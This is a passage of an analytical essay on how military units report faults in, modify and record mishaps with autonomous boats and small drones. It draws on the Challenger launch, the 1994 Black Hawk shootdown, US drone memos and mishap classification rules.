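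Research on aircraft carriers suggests that military discipline can expose faults as well as hide them. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, considered flight operations at sea the most extreme activity their group had studied. They describe authority on the flight deck moving to whoever was best placed to act, although they had expected a rigid hierarchy run on formal orders. Even the lowest-ranking sailor was obliged to halt flight operations on seeing a danger, without asking first. Sailors who were wrong were not punished, and those who were right often received public praise.

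The Navy's accident record offers some support. Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind* reports that the Navy lost 776 aircraft in 1954 and seven in 2015. However, these counts are not adjusted for changes in the number of aircraft, hours flown or engine quality. They are also not a test of Sagan's claim. Nobody can hide a destroyed aircraft, so the Navy could learn from crashes and still not find out about near misses.

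Roberts, a founder of the carrier research, acknowledges in *Advancing Organizational Reliability* that the group studied subunits, which may not represent the whole organisation. The Truman is also a carrier, but the sailors who stayed silent were helping to navigate it, not launching aircraft. A reliable culture can also break down within hours, as APSF (2003), a patient safety newsletter, says happened on the submarine USS Greeneville. In 2001 the submarine surfaced into a Japanese fishing vessel, killing nine people. According to the newsletter, a sonar operator and a technician had not questioned their captain, although their jobs required it.

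Leveson, Dulac and colleagues object that both schools fail to distinguish reliability from safety. The harbour boat, for example, would be reliable but dangerous if its recognition model turned it towards every buoy at dusk. A unit that completes every patrol with the boat may look excellent until there is an obstacle in its path.

Sagan's account probably applies better to autonomous systems than the carrier study does. On a flight deck, dozens of people can see a loose cable, and stopping work may save a life within seconds. When an autonomous boat makes an odd turn, there may be only one witness, and the turn may have no consequences for months. The carrier study is still useful because it shows that rank alone does not keep people from speaking up.

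### What happens to people who report

Some cases show why staff might fear reprisal for reporting safety problems. An Army physician who ran a programme for screening staff in secure biological laboratories told the Pentagon's inspector general that laboratory inspections were substandard and that employees were discouraged from reporting mishaps. The Army then reassigned her and threatened to dismiss her, according to the US Office of Special Counsel, which handles reprisal complaints from civilian federal employees. FEDweek reported that the office alleged retaliation over six years. The Army settled in August 2024, and the damages were among the largest the office had ever secured, according to its announcement, *OSC Obtains Corrective Action for U.S. Army Physician Who Reported Safety Issues* (2024).

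A few months later the same office announced a six-figure settlement for a Customs and Border Protection employee who had faced retaliation for disclosing helicopter safety problems. The case is only an analogy because the agency does law enforcement, and the settlement resolved the dispute without a ruling on the facts.

Both people won compensation, so their cases are poor evidence of how reporters usually fare, but they do show what form reprisal can take. A reassignment looks like an ordinary personnel decision, and the physician's dispute lasted longer than many commanders stay in post. Colleagues who watch such a case may decide to keep quiet even if they conclude that they would eventually win.

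Surveys could show how common this fear of reprisal is, but the available results measure something broader. A retired admiral and a retired Marine general surveyed 77 current and recently retired surface sailors for a group of Republican lawmakers. According to USNI News' *Lawmakers Survey* (2021), 94 per cent linked the Navy's recent failures to its culture and leadership. The sample is small, the sponsors were politicians, and sailors who criticised leadership were not necessarily reporting reprisal. A better survey is feasible, since GAO has already surveyed a representative sample of Navy officers about fatigue.

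### When only the operator saw it

Autonomy changes who can be blamed. The closest case among crewed ships involves the cruiser USS Gettysburg, part of the carrier USS Truman's group. On 22 December 2024 it fired missiles at two American fighters, shooting down one and narrowly missing the other. The crew had mistaken the aircraft for enemy cruise missiles, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025). Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports that investigators faulted people throughout the chain of command for not voicing concerns and for trusting the ship's technology too much, and that they blamed the captain most. The Navy also spent $55 million correcting deficiencies in the Aegis combat system, but those deficiencies did not spare the captain, who had given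 the order.

Nobody ordered the harbour boat to turn. If the crew is confident that the contractor's recognition model caused the turn, a report does the unit little harm and may bring a repair. The sailors who criticised Anduril's software in May 2025 were in roughly that position. If the cause might be a mistyped patrol boundary, a maintainer's unapproved change to a setting, or the commander's decision to run at dusk despite an earlier warning, the report exposes the unit to blame. Crews are therefore likely to report the faults they can attribute to someone else, and the programme office would learn much more about faults in the software than about poor use of it.

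Blaming the machine can also suit a commander. "Software anomaly" is an accepted explanation, and once it is on the incident form, fewer people will ask who sent the boat out after the second warning. The contractor and perhaps the programme office benefit from blaming the operator, because they then avoid a repair. The operator is usually the most junior of these parties and has the least access to the logs that could show what went wrong.

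The chance that a fault is reported also depends on how many people see it. If five people see it and each has an independent 20 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does so is 67 per cent (1 − 0.8⁵), compared with 20 per cent for a single witness. The 67 per cent figure is too optimistic because, as on the Truman, the same pressure can silence everyone on a watch at once. But the operator of a boat has no colleague who can confirm what happened, so a report that "it turned towards the buoy" is one junior person's word against a commander's impression that the boats are working well.

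A recording that the operator can save and send with one button would support the operator's account. But it would support the commander's if it showed that the operator had set the wrong boundary, so an operator who is unsure what caused the incident may hesitate to send it.

### Commanders who asked for bad news

By October 2017 the commanders responsible for the Navy's surface ships had begun to require reports of near misses and made the process non-punitive. Removing punishment lowers C in the reporting inequality. Because the reports are also compulsory, a sailor who files one is obeying an order and need not seem disloyal to shipmates. The Navy's reviewers welcomed the requirement, but it was too new for them to judge its effect.

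They also recommended ways to reduce the pressure itself. They proposed cancelling every existing mitigation plan until assessors had checked all the ships in Japan, which would stop captains from sailing on old paperwork. They also proposed a permanent group in the western Pacific to maintain, train and certify the ships, separate from the commanders who used them. Clark proposed that the Navy reward officers who hold back an unprepared ship, and that it let a commander below the chief of naval operations make that decision.

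The Truman's watch kept quiet more than seven years after those recommendations. A senior Navy official said in 2025 that the service had learned from the 2017 collisions but had 18,000 vacant positions at sea. According to GAO, surface sailors averaged 5.25 hours of sleep in the Navy's own assessment. A rule that encourages reports has a limited effect if crews remain too tired to notice a danger or too far behind schedule to stop for it.

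A boat unit could apply the flight deck's rule with less disruption than a carrier can, because halting one patrol does not leave aircraft circling with little fuel. Any operator could recall a boat without asking permission. The commander's reaction to the first false alarm would then matter more than the wording of the rule. If an operator recalls a boat in front of the admiral and the cause turns out to be spray on the lens, the rest of the crew will remember how the commander responded.

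## Why units change autonomy without approval

An operator who recalls the harbour boat from the buoy still has a patrol to run the next evening. The crew can keep the boat docked, steer it around the problem or change its software, which may take twenty minutes. No public study appears to measure how often military units change autonomy without approval. The two main theories of how such habits form are based on a shootdown of crewed helicopters and a space shuttle launch, so applying them to software is an inference.

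### From a fix to a habit

Suppose glare at dusk makes the recognition model mistake the buoy for a small craft. A technician finds the confidence threshold, the score the model must reach before the boat treats an object as a vessel, and raises it from 0.6 to 0.8. The boat stops turning towards buoys. The crew needed the boat for a two-week exercise, and official approval would have taken three weeks, so even a sound request would have been approved too late.

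Nothing goes wrong during the exercise, and the crew take this as a sign that the change was safe. But a higher threshold also makes the boat slower to recognise real small craft, and the crew cannot tell how much slower from two weeks with few kayaks about. The next crew inherits the setting with the boat. A technician in another company hears about it and copies the file. By spring, new operators learn 0.8 as the normal value, while the programme office's documents still list 0.6.

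Everyone involved had a sensible reason, and nobody decided to run a fleet on undocumented settings. The technician who made the fix knew it departed from the approved settings and may have guessed at the side effect, but the people who copied it know only that it works.

### Testing the wrong boat

Suppose four of the programme's twelve boats now use 0.8, and those four fail to give way to a kayak on one dusk run in ten, or about one run in 30 across the fleet. A crew reports it, and engineers load the official software on a test boat and run it past kayaks 60 times without a failure. These tests can't show how the altered boats behave, however many runs the engineers do. But 60 clean runs would normally be reassuring, so the engineers will probably put the report down to operator error.

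If the testers borrow one of the altered boats instead, they will attribute behaviour caused by the technician's setting to the official software. The contractor's next update may reset the threshold to 0.6, so that the boats turn towards buoys again and the crews blame the update. Or it may keep 0.8 but include a new model that scores objects differently, so that the same threshold has a different effect. After a collision, an investigator faces all these problems, and the crew has a motive to restore the official setting before anyone checks it.

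### The Black Hawk shootdown

Scott Snook, a US Army officer who taught at West Point, used the term "practical drift" to describe how local practice slowly departs from written procedure. His book *Friendly Fire* (2000) explains how two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq on 14 April 1994, killing all 26 people aboard the helicopters. The weather was clear, and the crew of an AWACS radar aircraft was controlling the airspace.

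Under the written rules, fighters were to sweep the no-fly zone before other aircraft entered it. Army helicopters often went in earlier because their missions did not fit the fighters' timetable. Pilots were also supposed to change their radio frequency and an electronic identification code on entering the zone. The Black Hawk crews kept the frequency and code they used in Turkey, and the AWACS controllers left them on that frequency. When the F-15 pilots checked for the zone's code, they found no match. They flew past to identify the helicopters, mistook them for Iraqi Hinds and fired. The AWACS crew had been in contact with the Black Hawks that morning but did not warn the fighters.

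In Snook's explanation, planners write rules for the worst case, when units depend closely on one another. On most days the units hardly affect one another, so the rules seem like a nuisance and each unit adapts them to its own work. The adapted versions succeed, sometimes for years. They can cause an accident when the units do depend on one another, because each follows its own habits while assuming that the others follow the written rules. The operation over Iraq had gone three years without such an accident, but its commanders could infer very little about the danger from that record.

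Drift was not the only cause. The fighter pilots simply misidentified the helicopters, and some of the separation came from the two services' purchases, since the fighters had anti-jamming radios that the helicopters lacked. But the case shows that competent people in several units can each make an adjustment that is harmless on its own and together remove most of the protection. The Air Force court-martialled one officer from the AWACS crew, and the court acquitted him.

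### The Challenger launch

The sociologist Diane Vaughan described a different process in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in a booster rocket, and hot gas escaped through it.

The joint's designers had not expected hot gas to damage the rings. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded one. They calculated that a ring could lose more material and still seal, and judged the risk acceptable. Later flights brought deeper erosion and some gas leaking past a ring. Each time, the engineers studied the damage, found an explanation and widened the range of damage they would accept. Each safe return seemed to confirm their analysis. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance, and the Navy's reviewers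 used nearly the same phrase for the ships based in Japan.

The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, recommended waiting for warmer weather. The worst leak so far had followed the coldest launch, when the rings were at about 12°C, and the forecast was far colder. NASA managers challenged the evidence. Thiokol's managers asked to talk privately, then reversed the recommendation.

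Vaughan argued that the managers who approved the Challenger launch followed the rules, contrary to the usual account that they broke them and gambled under schedule pressure. They held the required reviews, and they regarded the joint as an acceptable risk because their organisations had spent years documenting it as one. The engineers' protest complicates her account, since it shows that some of those closest to the joint did not think this launch was normal. She answered that the same engineers had helped to justify the earlier flights, so on the night before the launch they were arguing against their own record with incomplete data.

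### What the two theories predict for software

In Snook's case, people stopped following the written rules, which had not changed, and no central office noticed. Vaughan's case differs because officials changed the standard itself and signed off on every step.

If the boats' settings have moved away from the approved version, one company might run a threshold of 0.8 and another 0.7, while the documents list 0.6. Trouble is most likely when both companies patrol the same harbour and each crew expects the other's boats to give way as the manual describes. An inspector can find these changes by comparing each boat's software and settings with the approved version.

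That check would find nothing if the programme office were normalizing the fault. Suppose the office lists the turn towards the buoy as a known issue, acceptable as long as the boat stops 30 metres short. Six months later it accepts 20 metres, and then 10. Every boat still runs approved software, and every acceptance is signed. Someone has to compare the latest accepted behaviour with the designers' original intent to see the problem, and a person who signed the earlier acceptances is badly placed to do that.

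An unapproved setting can also become the official one. If the programme office discovers that a third of its boats have used 0.8 for months without a reported collision, it may adopt 0.8 officially. That might be the right setting, but nobody recorded how many runs the boats made at 0.8 or how many kayakers had to move, so the lack of reported collisions is much weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

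### What American units may now change

US forces have recently let units improvise a good deal with small drones. The Department of Defense's *Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance* (2025), the July memorandum that also set the squad deadline, calls for a buying strategy that allows "24-hour modifications by frontline personnel". Colonels and Navy captains may buy, test and train with small drones, including prototypes and drones built by their own troops, but they may not delegate this authority. The memo covers aircraft of up to 55 pounds (25 kilograms), so it gives the harbour boat's crew no new freedom.

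The memo also calls for troops to be able to swap software packages at the front. Updates should take hours, after an automated cybersecurity check and a quick authorisation from the command, and engineers should retrain models nightly on the day's data. A cybersecurity check looks for malicious or vulnerable code, so it would not catch a model that had learned to follow the wrong vehicles. The memo requires no equivalent check of the drone's behaviour, and it exempts small drones from most airworthiness requirements.

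Superiors are to rate contracting officers and programme executives on speed of delivery, flexibility and responsiveness. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts that they will put less effort into tasks that aren't rated, such as recording which software version is on which drone. Hegseth also wrote that "our major risk is risk-avoidance".

Breaking Defense's *Hegseth orders military to ‘unleash’ use of small drones in new memo* (2025) described the order as enabling troops to modify small drones as necessary in the field. A soldier who knew only that could honestly believe that any change was allowed. The order is narrower on autonomy, letting colonels test autonomous small drones only if the drones are non-lethal, the environment is controlled and the base commander is involved.

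In January 2026 the Department of the Army (2026) issued interim cybersecurity guidance that exempts small drones from needing an authority to operate, the usual security approval for a system, as long as they connect only to their own controllers, screens and accessories. Colonels must coordinate radio frequencies and protect the drones' data. These rules keep a compromised drone from infecting the Army's network, but they don't protect bystanders. A unit could fit a standalone drone with a new recognition module without having to request approval under the guidance.

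Marine units leave more of a paper trail. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Update to Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Policy* (2025) requires colonels to send headquarters the signed paperwork for the drones they buy and authorise, and Marines still need a flight clearance from the Navy's aviation command. But the filing requirement covers only the purchase and approval, not later changes to a drone's settings.

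The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), the instruction on software and AI-assisted development in force since September, is the broadest of these rules. It covers software in operational use, whatever its price, including firmware (the code built into a device), so it applies to the harbour boat and to a technician's edit on a drone. Whoever fields an AI-enabled capability must set performance benchmarks, verify them before deployment and monitor them in use. Read literally, this would require a check after every night's retraining.

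The instruction also bars troops from putting non-public military code into an AI service that the Department has not approved, and it holds developers accountable for code that AI writes. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, took this to mean that personnel could be held responsible if things go badly. The ban on unapproved services matters for field modification because AI coding tools let a soldier with no programming training rewrite a drone's follow routine in an evening. A soldier who uses an unapproved chatbot to do this breaks the instruction, even if a colonel would have welcomed the result.

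The table applies these rules to five changes to a small drone. The classifications are inferences, because none of the documents sorts modifications by how they affect autonomous behaviour.

| Change | Does it alter what the drone does on its own? | Position under the rules |
|---|---|---|
| New frame or propellers | Usually not | Within the colonel's authority |
| New radio to avoid jamming | Not directly, but it changes how often the link drops and the drone flies itself | Within the colonel's authority, with frequencies coordinated |
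| Different camera feeding the same recognition model | Yes, because the model receives different images | Looks like a hardware swap, and no rule clearly requires a test of behaviour |
| New recognition model on an unarmed drone | Yes | Benchmarks under the September instruction, but no set procedure for a unit's own workshop |
| Module that lets an armed drone choose its own targets | Yes | Senior review under Directive 3000.09, and outside the colonel's authority to test |

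A hardware swap can therefore be an autonomy change, and units are most likely to misjudge this when they swap a camera. The gap in the rules is widest for unarmed drones that never connect to a military network. Directive 3000.09 excludes them, and the Army's guidance waives their security approval. The September instruction covers them, but its procedures are written for a development team with automated build and test tools. A squad at a workbench has no obvious way to produce the required evidence. The human who approves AI-written safety-critical changes also does not have to be independent, so the approver could be the sergeant who wanted the change.

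### The explosives memo

One documented accident involved haste and improvisation. A Special Forces soldier was troubleshooting a drone indoors when he tried to disconnect a small pyrotechnic cartridge, a training device that imitates battlefield explosions. It went off, cutting his arm and face and giving him a concussion. He soon returned to duty. In March 2026, a civilian explosives safety specialist at Fort Polk, Louisiana, sent a memo about the drone to the safety director of the Army's special operations command. CBS News' *Pentagon rush to counter drone threat may be undermining safety standards* first reported the memo.

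The specialist suspected static electricity or electromagnetic radiation. A badly secured relay switch may have let current pass through the drone's carbon-fibre frame to the cartridge. The Army had not given the cartridge a full material release, its formal finding that an item is safe and supportable in use. The specialist acknowledged the unit's skill at improvising but warned that "basic explosive safety principles are being ignored" in the rush to deal with drones, and that this would lead to more accidents.

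The suspected fault was electrical, and nothing in the CBS account suggests that autonomy was involved. The account also does not establish whether anyone had approved the way the soldiers attached the cartridge. Colonel Allie Scott, a spokesperson for the special operations command, confirmed that the memo was genuine but told CBS that the specialist's comments appeared to be opinion and not based in fact. The specialist had more than 20 years' experience in safety work, but a single accident cannot show that the whole Department is moving too fast.

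The suspected mechanism also applies to software in one respect. A carbon-fibre frame, a relay and a cartridge can each work as intended and still be dangerous together, and a unit that combines parts in its own workshop may be the first to try that combination. The same is true of a camera from one supplier and a recognition model from another. But a software failure may not leave physical evidence like the damaged drone that an investigator could examine after the explosion.

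### Ukraine's case for local freedom

Ukrainian units modify drones under fire, and far more freely than American units do. Many run workshops near the front where technicians change radio frequencies, reload flight software and fit new warheads or guidance modules. Russian jamming can change within weeks, so many fixes would stop working before a slow central process approved them. A central office also could not inspect every drone, because Ukrainian companies were on track to build 2.5 to 3 million in 2025, according to TWZ's *Pentagon Just Made A Massive, Long Overdue Shift To Arm Its Troops* (2025).

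Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the British think tank RUSI, in *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War* (2025), attributed 60 to 70 per cent of damaged and destroyed Russian equipment to tactical drones. Some of the most valuable modifications to these drones are changes to their autonomy. In a 2025 study for CSIS, Kateryna Bondar reported that modules which steer a drone through the last part of its flight raised the share of successful strikes from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. Those figures do not come from a controlled trial, and better crews may have received the modules first. Even so, a much smaller gain would be worth a lot to a unit whose radio links keep failing.

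In Ukraine, units also earn points for hits confirmed on video and exchange them for equipment, so a modification that leads to more hits soon brings the unit more equipment. The scheme gives no comparable reward for reporting a drone that behaved oddly and hit nothing.

The drawbacks are less well documented, and there appears to be no public count of Ukrainian accidents or anomalies caused by field modification. Watling and Reynolds estimated that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukraine's small first-person-view attack drones failed to reach their targets. Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak volunteer who flew such drones, wrote in the online journal War on the Rocks in 2025 that about a quarter of those his team received had a fault that prevented take-off. Neither figure isolates the effect of local changes, since jamming, bad weather and cheap manufacture also cause failures. Ukrainian forces sometimes jam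 their own drones too, and this becomes harder to avoid if neighbouring units change frequencies independently. The helicopters and fighters over Iraq were similarly using different frequencies.

The Ukrainian case is strongest for cheap one-way drones over a battlefield, where people die within days if a change is delayed, and a bad change to one drone lasts for a single flight. The harbour boat operates in peacetime and returns every evening to water it shares with kayakers, and a bad setting stays aboard until someone removes it. An American unit training at home can usually wait a day for an answer, but it is much less likely to wait three weeks.

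### Making the approved route the easier one

The September instruction aims partly to "make the secure path the easy path" for development teams, and the same idea would suit a drone workshop. The Department has already tried a version of quick approval for counter-drone systems, in a memo that Hegseth signed in September 2026. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that he reissued it in corrected form in November. Under the memo, officials are to give interim or time-limited approvals where tests show low or manageable risk, while the longer paperwork continues. According to ExecutiveGov, every obstacle to approval has someone responsible for it and a deadline, and officials must reuse clearances that another service has already granted.

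Parts of that model would work badly for autonomy changes. Officials must sign an explanation when they refuse a request, so a busy official would find it easier to approve. If an office does not respond within 30 days, the requester notifies the secretary's staff, but by then the two-week exercise is over. According to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, the memo bars repeat safety reviews only while the configuration stays the same. If units have made their own changes, nobody can be sure that two boats of the same type have the same configuration.

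Quick approval can also lead to too little testing. In June 2026, US senator Gallego asked Hegseth how he would limit the risks if the update of Directive 3000.09 compressed testing (Gallego, 2026). For small changes, the programme office could do most of the testing in advance. Engineers could try the boat with thresholds from 0.55 to 0.7 and let crews choose any value in that range without asking. A crew that wanted 0.8 would ask a duty engineer, who would answer the same day, and any approval would expire after two weeks. The programme office would then have to decide whether to test 0.8 properly and adopt it or return the boat to 0.6. If the office keeps renewing the approval instead, it repeats what happened with the O-rings, so someone who did not grant the first renewal should decide on the second.

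Version control makes it possible to check such approvals. It records each change with a label, author, time and reason, and keeps the old version. A computer can reduce a boat's software to a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, and compare it with the approved one whenever the boat docks. The fingerprint has to cover settings, recognition models and patrol boundaries as well as code, or it would miss changes like the technician's 0.8. The record also has to work without a network, because standalone drones cannot report their versions to headquarters.

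Rollback means returning to an earlier version, and the September instruction lists it among the features that software needs. If a crew can restore last week's approved software in five minutes, the programme office can approve changes sooner, because a mistake will not last as long. The boat should save its logs and a copy of the current version before it reverts, so that rollback does not erase the evidence of what was wrong. However, the old software may not work with a newly fitted camera, and it brings back whatever problem the crew was trying to fix.

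The first version check will expose every change crews have already made. If commanders punish crews for these changes, technicians will learn to restore the official settings before docking and reload their own afterwards. A programme office could instead give crews a month to register existing changes without penalty. The office would then learn which boats run at 0.8 and why their crews thought this was necessary.

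## Which events the rules record

When a crew registers an altered setting, the programme office learns which software is on the boat, but not what the boat did while running it. Under US rules, the boat's behaviour is officially recorded mainly if something broke or somebody got hurt. These rules apply directly to drones, so interpreting them takes less guesswork than drawing lessons from the Osprey or the destroyers. How units apply the rules is less clear, and the published accident rates cover aircraft much larger than those a squad carries.

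### How a mishap gets its class

The main rule is the Department of Defense's Instruction 6055.07, *Mishap Notification, Investigation, Reporting, and Record Keeping* (2011). Semper Admin Portal's *DODI 6055.07* still listed it with its 2011 effective date in May 2026. Staff first establish whether an event caused unintended death, injury, illness or property damage. If it didn't, it is not a mishap. Staff then check 21 exemptions, including damage by enemy action and "intentional or expected damage" to equipment in authorised testing or combat training. They classify any remaining event by its worst consequence.

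| Class | Property damage | Injury |
|---|---|---|
| A | $2.5 million or more, or a destroyed aircraft | Death or permanent total disability |
| B | $600,000 to under $2.5 million | Permanent partial disability, or three or more people admitted to hospital |
| C | $60,000 to under $600,000 | At least one day off work after the day of the injury |
| D | $25,000 to under $60,000 | Other recordable injury, usually one that needs more than first aid |
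| E | Under $25,000 | Anything less |

The U.S. Navy's safety command lists these amounts. The instruction, last amended in 2019, still has lower ones, such as $2 million for Class A. Under the instruction, each service defines what comes below Class D.

The destruction of an aircraft is a Class A mishap whatever the aircraft cost, unless it is a drone in Groups 1 to 3. The Pentagon sorts drones into five groups, mainly by take-off weight. Group 1 goes up to 20 pounds (9 kilograms), Group 2 up to 55 pounds (25 kilograms) and Group 3 up to 1,320 pounds (about 600 kilograms). Groups 4 and 5 are heavier. Destroying a drone as heavy as a small car therefore doesn't by itself make a mishap Class A. The instruction's glossary has a broader exclusion, under which the loss of a drone of any size is Class A only if the cost or an injury makes it so. The two passages conflict for Groups 4 and 5, though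 drones that large usually cost enough to be Class A anyway.

The exclusion keeps investigators from being overwhelmed, as they would be if they had to treat every broken quadcopter like a crashed fighter jet. But an event's class also determines how thoroughly anyone has to investigate its cause.

### One altered drone, several outcomes

Suppose an Army squad is training with a $30,000 Group 1 drone. A soldier has altered its follow routine without approval, and the drone turns towards the squad instead of trailing a vehicle. It lands in the grass a few metres away, undamaged.

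Nobody was hurt, so the landing is not a mishap. The instruction directs staff to end the procedure and "consider" treating the event as a near miss under their own service's guidance. The landing plainly was a near miss, but the instruction does not require the squad to tell anyone. Any duty to do so would have to come from the Army's rules or the commander.

If the drone hits a tree and is wrecked, the crash is a Class D mishap unless staff exempt the loss as expected damage in combat training. The Army must send data on such a mishap to a Pentagon-wide safety database within five working days of recording it. The instruction does not require a safety investigation of a Class D mishap that damaged only property. But it does require a legal investigation, which gathers evidence for claims and discipline, when a mishap involves the loss of an aircraft. Read literally, that rule covers this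 crash, because the definition of "aircraft" includes drones, though units probably do not run a legal investigation for every small drone they lose.

If the drone stays intact but its propeller strikes a soldier, the class depends on the wound.

| Outcome | Class | Safety investigation required | Programme office must analyse the hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lands harmlessly | Not a mishap | No | No |
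| Drone destroyed, nobody hurt | D | No | No |
| Soldier needs stitches but misses no work | D | Yes | No |
| Soldier misses the next day's work | C | Yes | No |
| Soldier loses the sight of one eye | B | Yes | Yes |
| Soldier dies | A | Yes | Yes |

Every row of the table involves the same altered routine. The programme office has to analyse the hazard only in Class A and B mishaps related to the system, so whether engineers must examine the software can depend on a few centimetres' difference in a propeller's path. If the unit bought or built the drone itself, there may be no programme office to do the analysis. A Class A mishap can also happen without any fault in the drone, for example when an operator flies it into a $3 million radar.

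The death would also require a legal investigation and a report within 45 days to a safety office under the defence secretary. The Army's casualty office would be told of the investigation as soon as it opened. If the wrecked drone was carrying explosives, the unit would have to notify the Department's explosives safety board, even if nothing exploded.

Different rules apply in combat. If the drone wounded a soldier on its own side during an engagement, that would be friendly fire, which requires both a safety and a legal investigation, and notice within 48 hours, whatever the class. The address given for the notice is that of US Joint Forces Command, which the Pentagon closed in 2011. A crash that the crew blames on Russian or Chinese jamming could be exempt as damage by enemy action, which would make it easy to miss a software fault that appears only when the radio link drops.

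Harm is still a practical trigger for a record because a safety officer can check a repair bill or a sick note the same day, while an engineer may need weeks to judge how serious a software fault is. But a harmless event leaves the safety officer nothing to check, and a fault may cause many such events before it injures someone.

### The "flying FLIPL"

The possibility of having to pay for a lost drone was a more immediate worry for soldiers than its mishap class. The Army treated every drone as "nonexpendable property", which it had to track item by item, so a loss could lead to a Financial Liability Investigation of Property Loss (FLIPL) to decide whether a soldier should pay. Colonel Nick Ryan, who managed the Army's drone requirements, said in Breaking Defense's *US Army takes on most effective counter-drone system yet* (2024) that soldiers called one model "the flying FLIPL" and never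 wanted to fly it. If it crashed, he said, they had to search the ground for it or go through the investigation, even in a combat zone.

An investigation could cost more than the drone. Breaking Defense's *Army to soldiers* reports that Greg Besaw, a senior logistics officer, put the cost of a sergeant first class's time at $8,000 to $9,000 per investigation. Ryan also said soldiers might put themselves at risk in combat to recover a drone and avoid the paperwork.

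Ryan described the investigation as automatic, but other officials said it was not always mandatory. Sydney Smith, who directed supply policy at Army headquarters, told Breaking Defense that commanders had long been able to write off a drone they could not retrieve, if the loss was clearly not due to negligence or misconduct. A lieutenant colonel could sign the write-off memo for a drone worth less than $10,000 with no sensitive parts, and a colonel could do so up to $250,000, enough to cover the $30,000 drone in the example. Smith blamed the confusion partly on the Army's property manual, which put the chapters on liability first, and partly on a culture of "almost a presumption of guilt".

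Crews were thus avoiding a penalty that was often optional, apparently because they did not know commanders had a choice. The account comes from officials who wanted the policy changed, and none said how many drones went unused. But they were criticising their own service's rules, and they agreed that soldiers were reluctant to fly.

The investigations were also a poor way to learn about faults. A soldier whose pay was at stake had a reason to blame a lost signal. Once the investigating officer had cleared the soldier, the cause of the lost signal no longer affected who paid.

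### Drones as ammunition

The July 2025 memorandum on drone dominance ordered the services to account for Group 1 and 2 drones as "consumable commodities, not durable property". Army spokesperson Steve Warren said the aim was in many cases to treat them like artillery shells and ammunition, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon's drone policy changes expected to help soldiers fly through red tape*. In February 2026 Ryan said that liability investigations should no longer worry soldiers, but the Army was still deciding whether to classify its new drones as attritable, consumable, expendable or durable, Breaking Defense reported.

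Removing the fear of losing drones should help training, because beginners crash them. In *Drone Dominance in Contact* (Small Wars Journal, 2025), three soldiers from a brigade of the 10th Mountain Division described a year of drone flying and considered it highly likely that new operators would lose connection with a drone and crash it somewhere unknown. If each crash put somebody's pay at risk, few soldiers would volunteer to learn.

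The same account shows that fear was only one of the limits on flying. In the 90 days between two exercises, the brigade's reconnaissance company could afford to repair only three of its six Vesper drones. Flying practice had needed five weeks' notice until the division opened its motor pools to drones in October 2025. The brigade also marked launch sites with bright panels and fitted drones with GPS tags so that it could find them after a crash. Even a drone classed as consumable for accounting purposes can be hard to replace, which gives the unit a reason to recover the wreck and so helps anyone investigating the crash.

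The new category could also weaken the mishap record. A U.S. Marine Corps message of November 2025 says that losing an "attritable" drone is acceptable, while "consumable" implies that the loss is intended. The U.S. Army's *Army UAS and Launched Effects Summit Begins at Fort Rucker* reports that Ryan told an Army conference that soldiers should expect reasonable losses of small drones in training. Instruction 6055.07 exempts expected damage in combat training, and "no further action is required" for exempt events. A safety officer could easily conclude that a crashed consumable needs no mishap report.

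That conclusion confuses two meanings of "expected". A unit may expect to lose ten drones in a month without expecting any of them to chase its own soldiers. Suppose a brigade loses 100 drones in a year, 90 through beginners' mistakes and ten through a faulty follow routine. If it writes off all 100 as training losses, its records will not distinguish the ten faults from the 90 mistakes, and the next delivery will arrive with the same fault. This risk is an inference from the exemption's wording, as no published case appears to show a unit using it in this way.

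### Did anything replace the paperwork?

The July memorandum contains no general duty to report anomalies, and none appears to have replaced the old investigations. The data that units log for nightly retraining might include a recording of the drone's turn, but nobody has to search it for odd behaviour. The Department of Defense also ordered a rating system for its list of approved drones and parts, with lessons learned from training. An operator could use it to warn others about a drone, but the memorandum does not require this.

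The Marines kept a narrower reporting duty. Under the November message, the drones that their units buy or build are consumable, but units must report any incident that causes injury, death, property damage or the unintentional loss of a drone. The message would require a Marine squad to report the wreck under the tree but not the harmless landing. The Marine Corps only encourages units to share lessons with the rest of the service.

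Ammunition is a better precedent for reporting drone malfunctions than the comparison with shells suggests. The Army has a separate regulation, AR 75-1, for investigating and reporting malfunctions of ammunition and explosives, according to a summary in the standards catalogue GlobalSpec. A soldier who fires a shell does not have to account for it, but if it malfunctions, the Army still wants to know, because the rest of the batch may have the same defect. The case for reporting malfunctions is stronger for software, since every drone running a given version has the same code. It is unclear whether AR 75-1 covers armed drones, and a faulty follow routine on an unarmed drone is far from the regulation's subject.

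Pressure to reduce paperwork also affects safety records. An earlier Army drive to prioritize "readiness and lethality" ended the requirement for unit safety officers to keep motor vehicle mishap reports, according to the U.S. Army's *The Army Safety and Occupational Health Program*. Dropping a form can be sensible if another office holds the same information, but the form may be the only record of an anomaly that harmed nobody.

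### What the Army's drone accident rates show

The published Army figures mostly concern two larger aircraft, the Shadow and the Gray Eagle. Koch (2021) analysed them for the Army's safety centre in *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Safety*. Shadow flight hours fell from 77,286 in fiscal year 2017 to about 30,700 in 2021, while the rate of Class B and C mishaps nearly doubled.

The Shadow's mishap rate per flight hour nearly doubled while its flight hours fell by 60 per cent, which implies roughly a fifth fewer mishaps in total (2 × 0.4 = 0.8). The rate may have risen because crews flew too little to stay in practice, but ageing aircraft or a change in the kind of flying that remained could also explain the rise.

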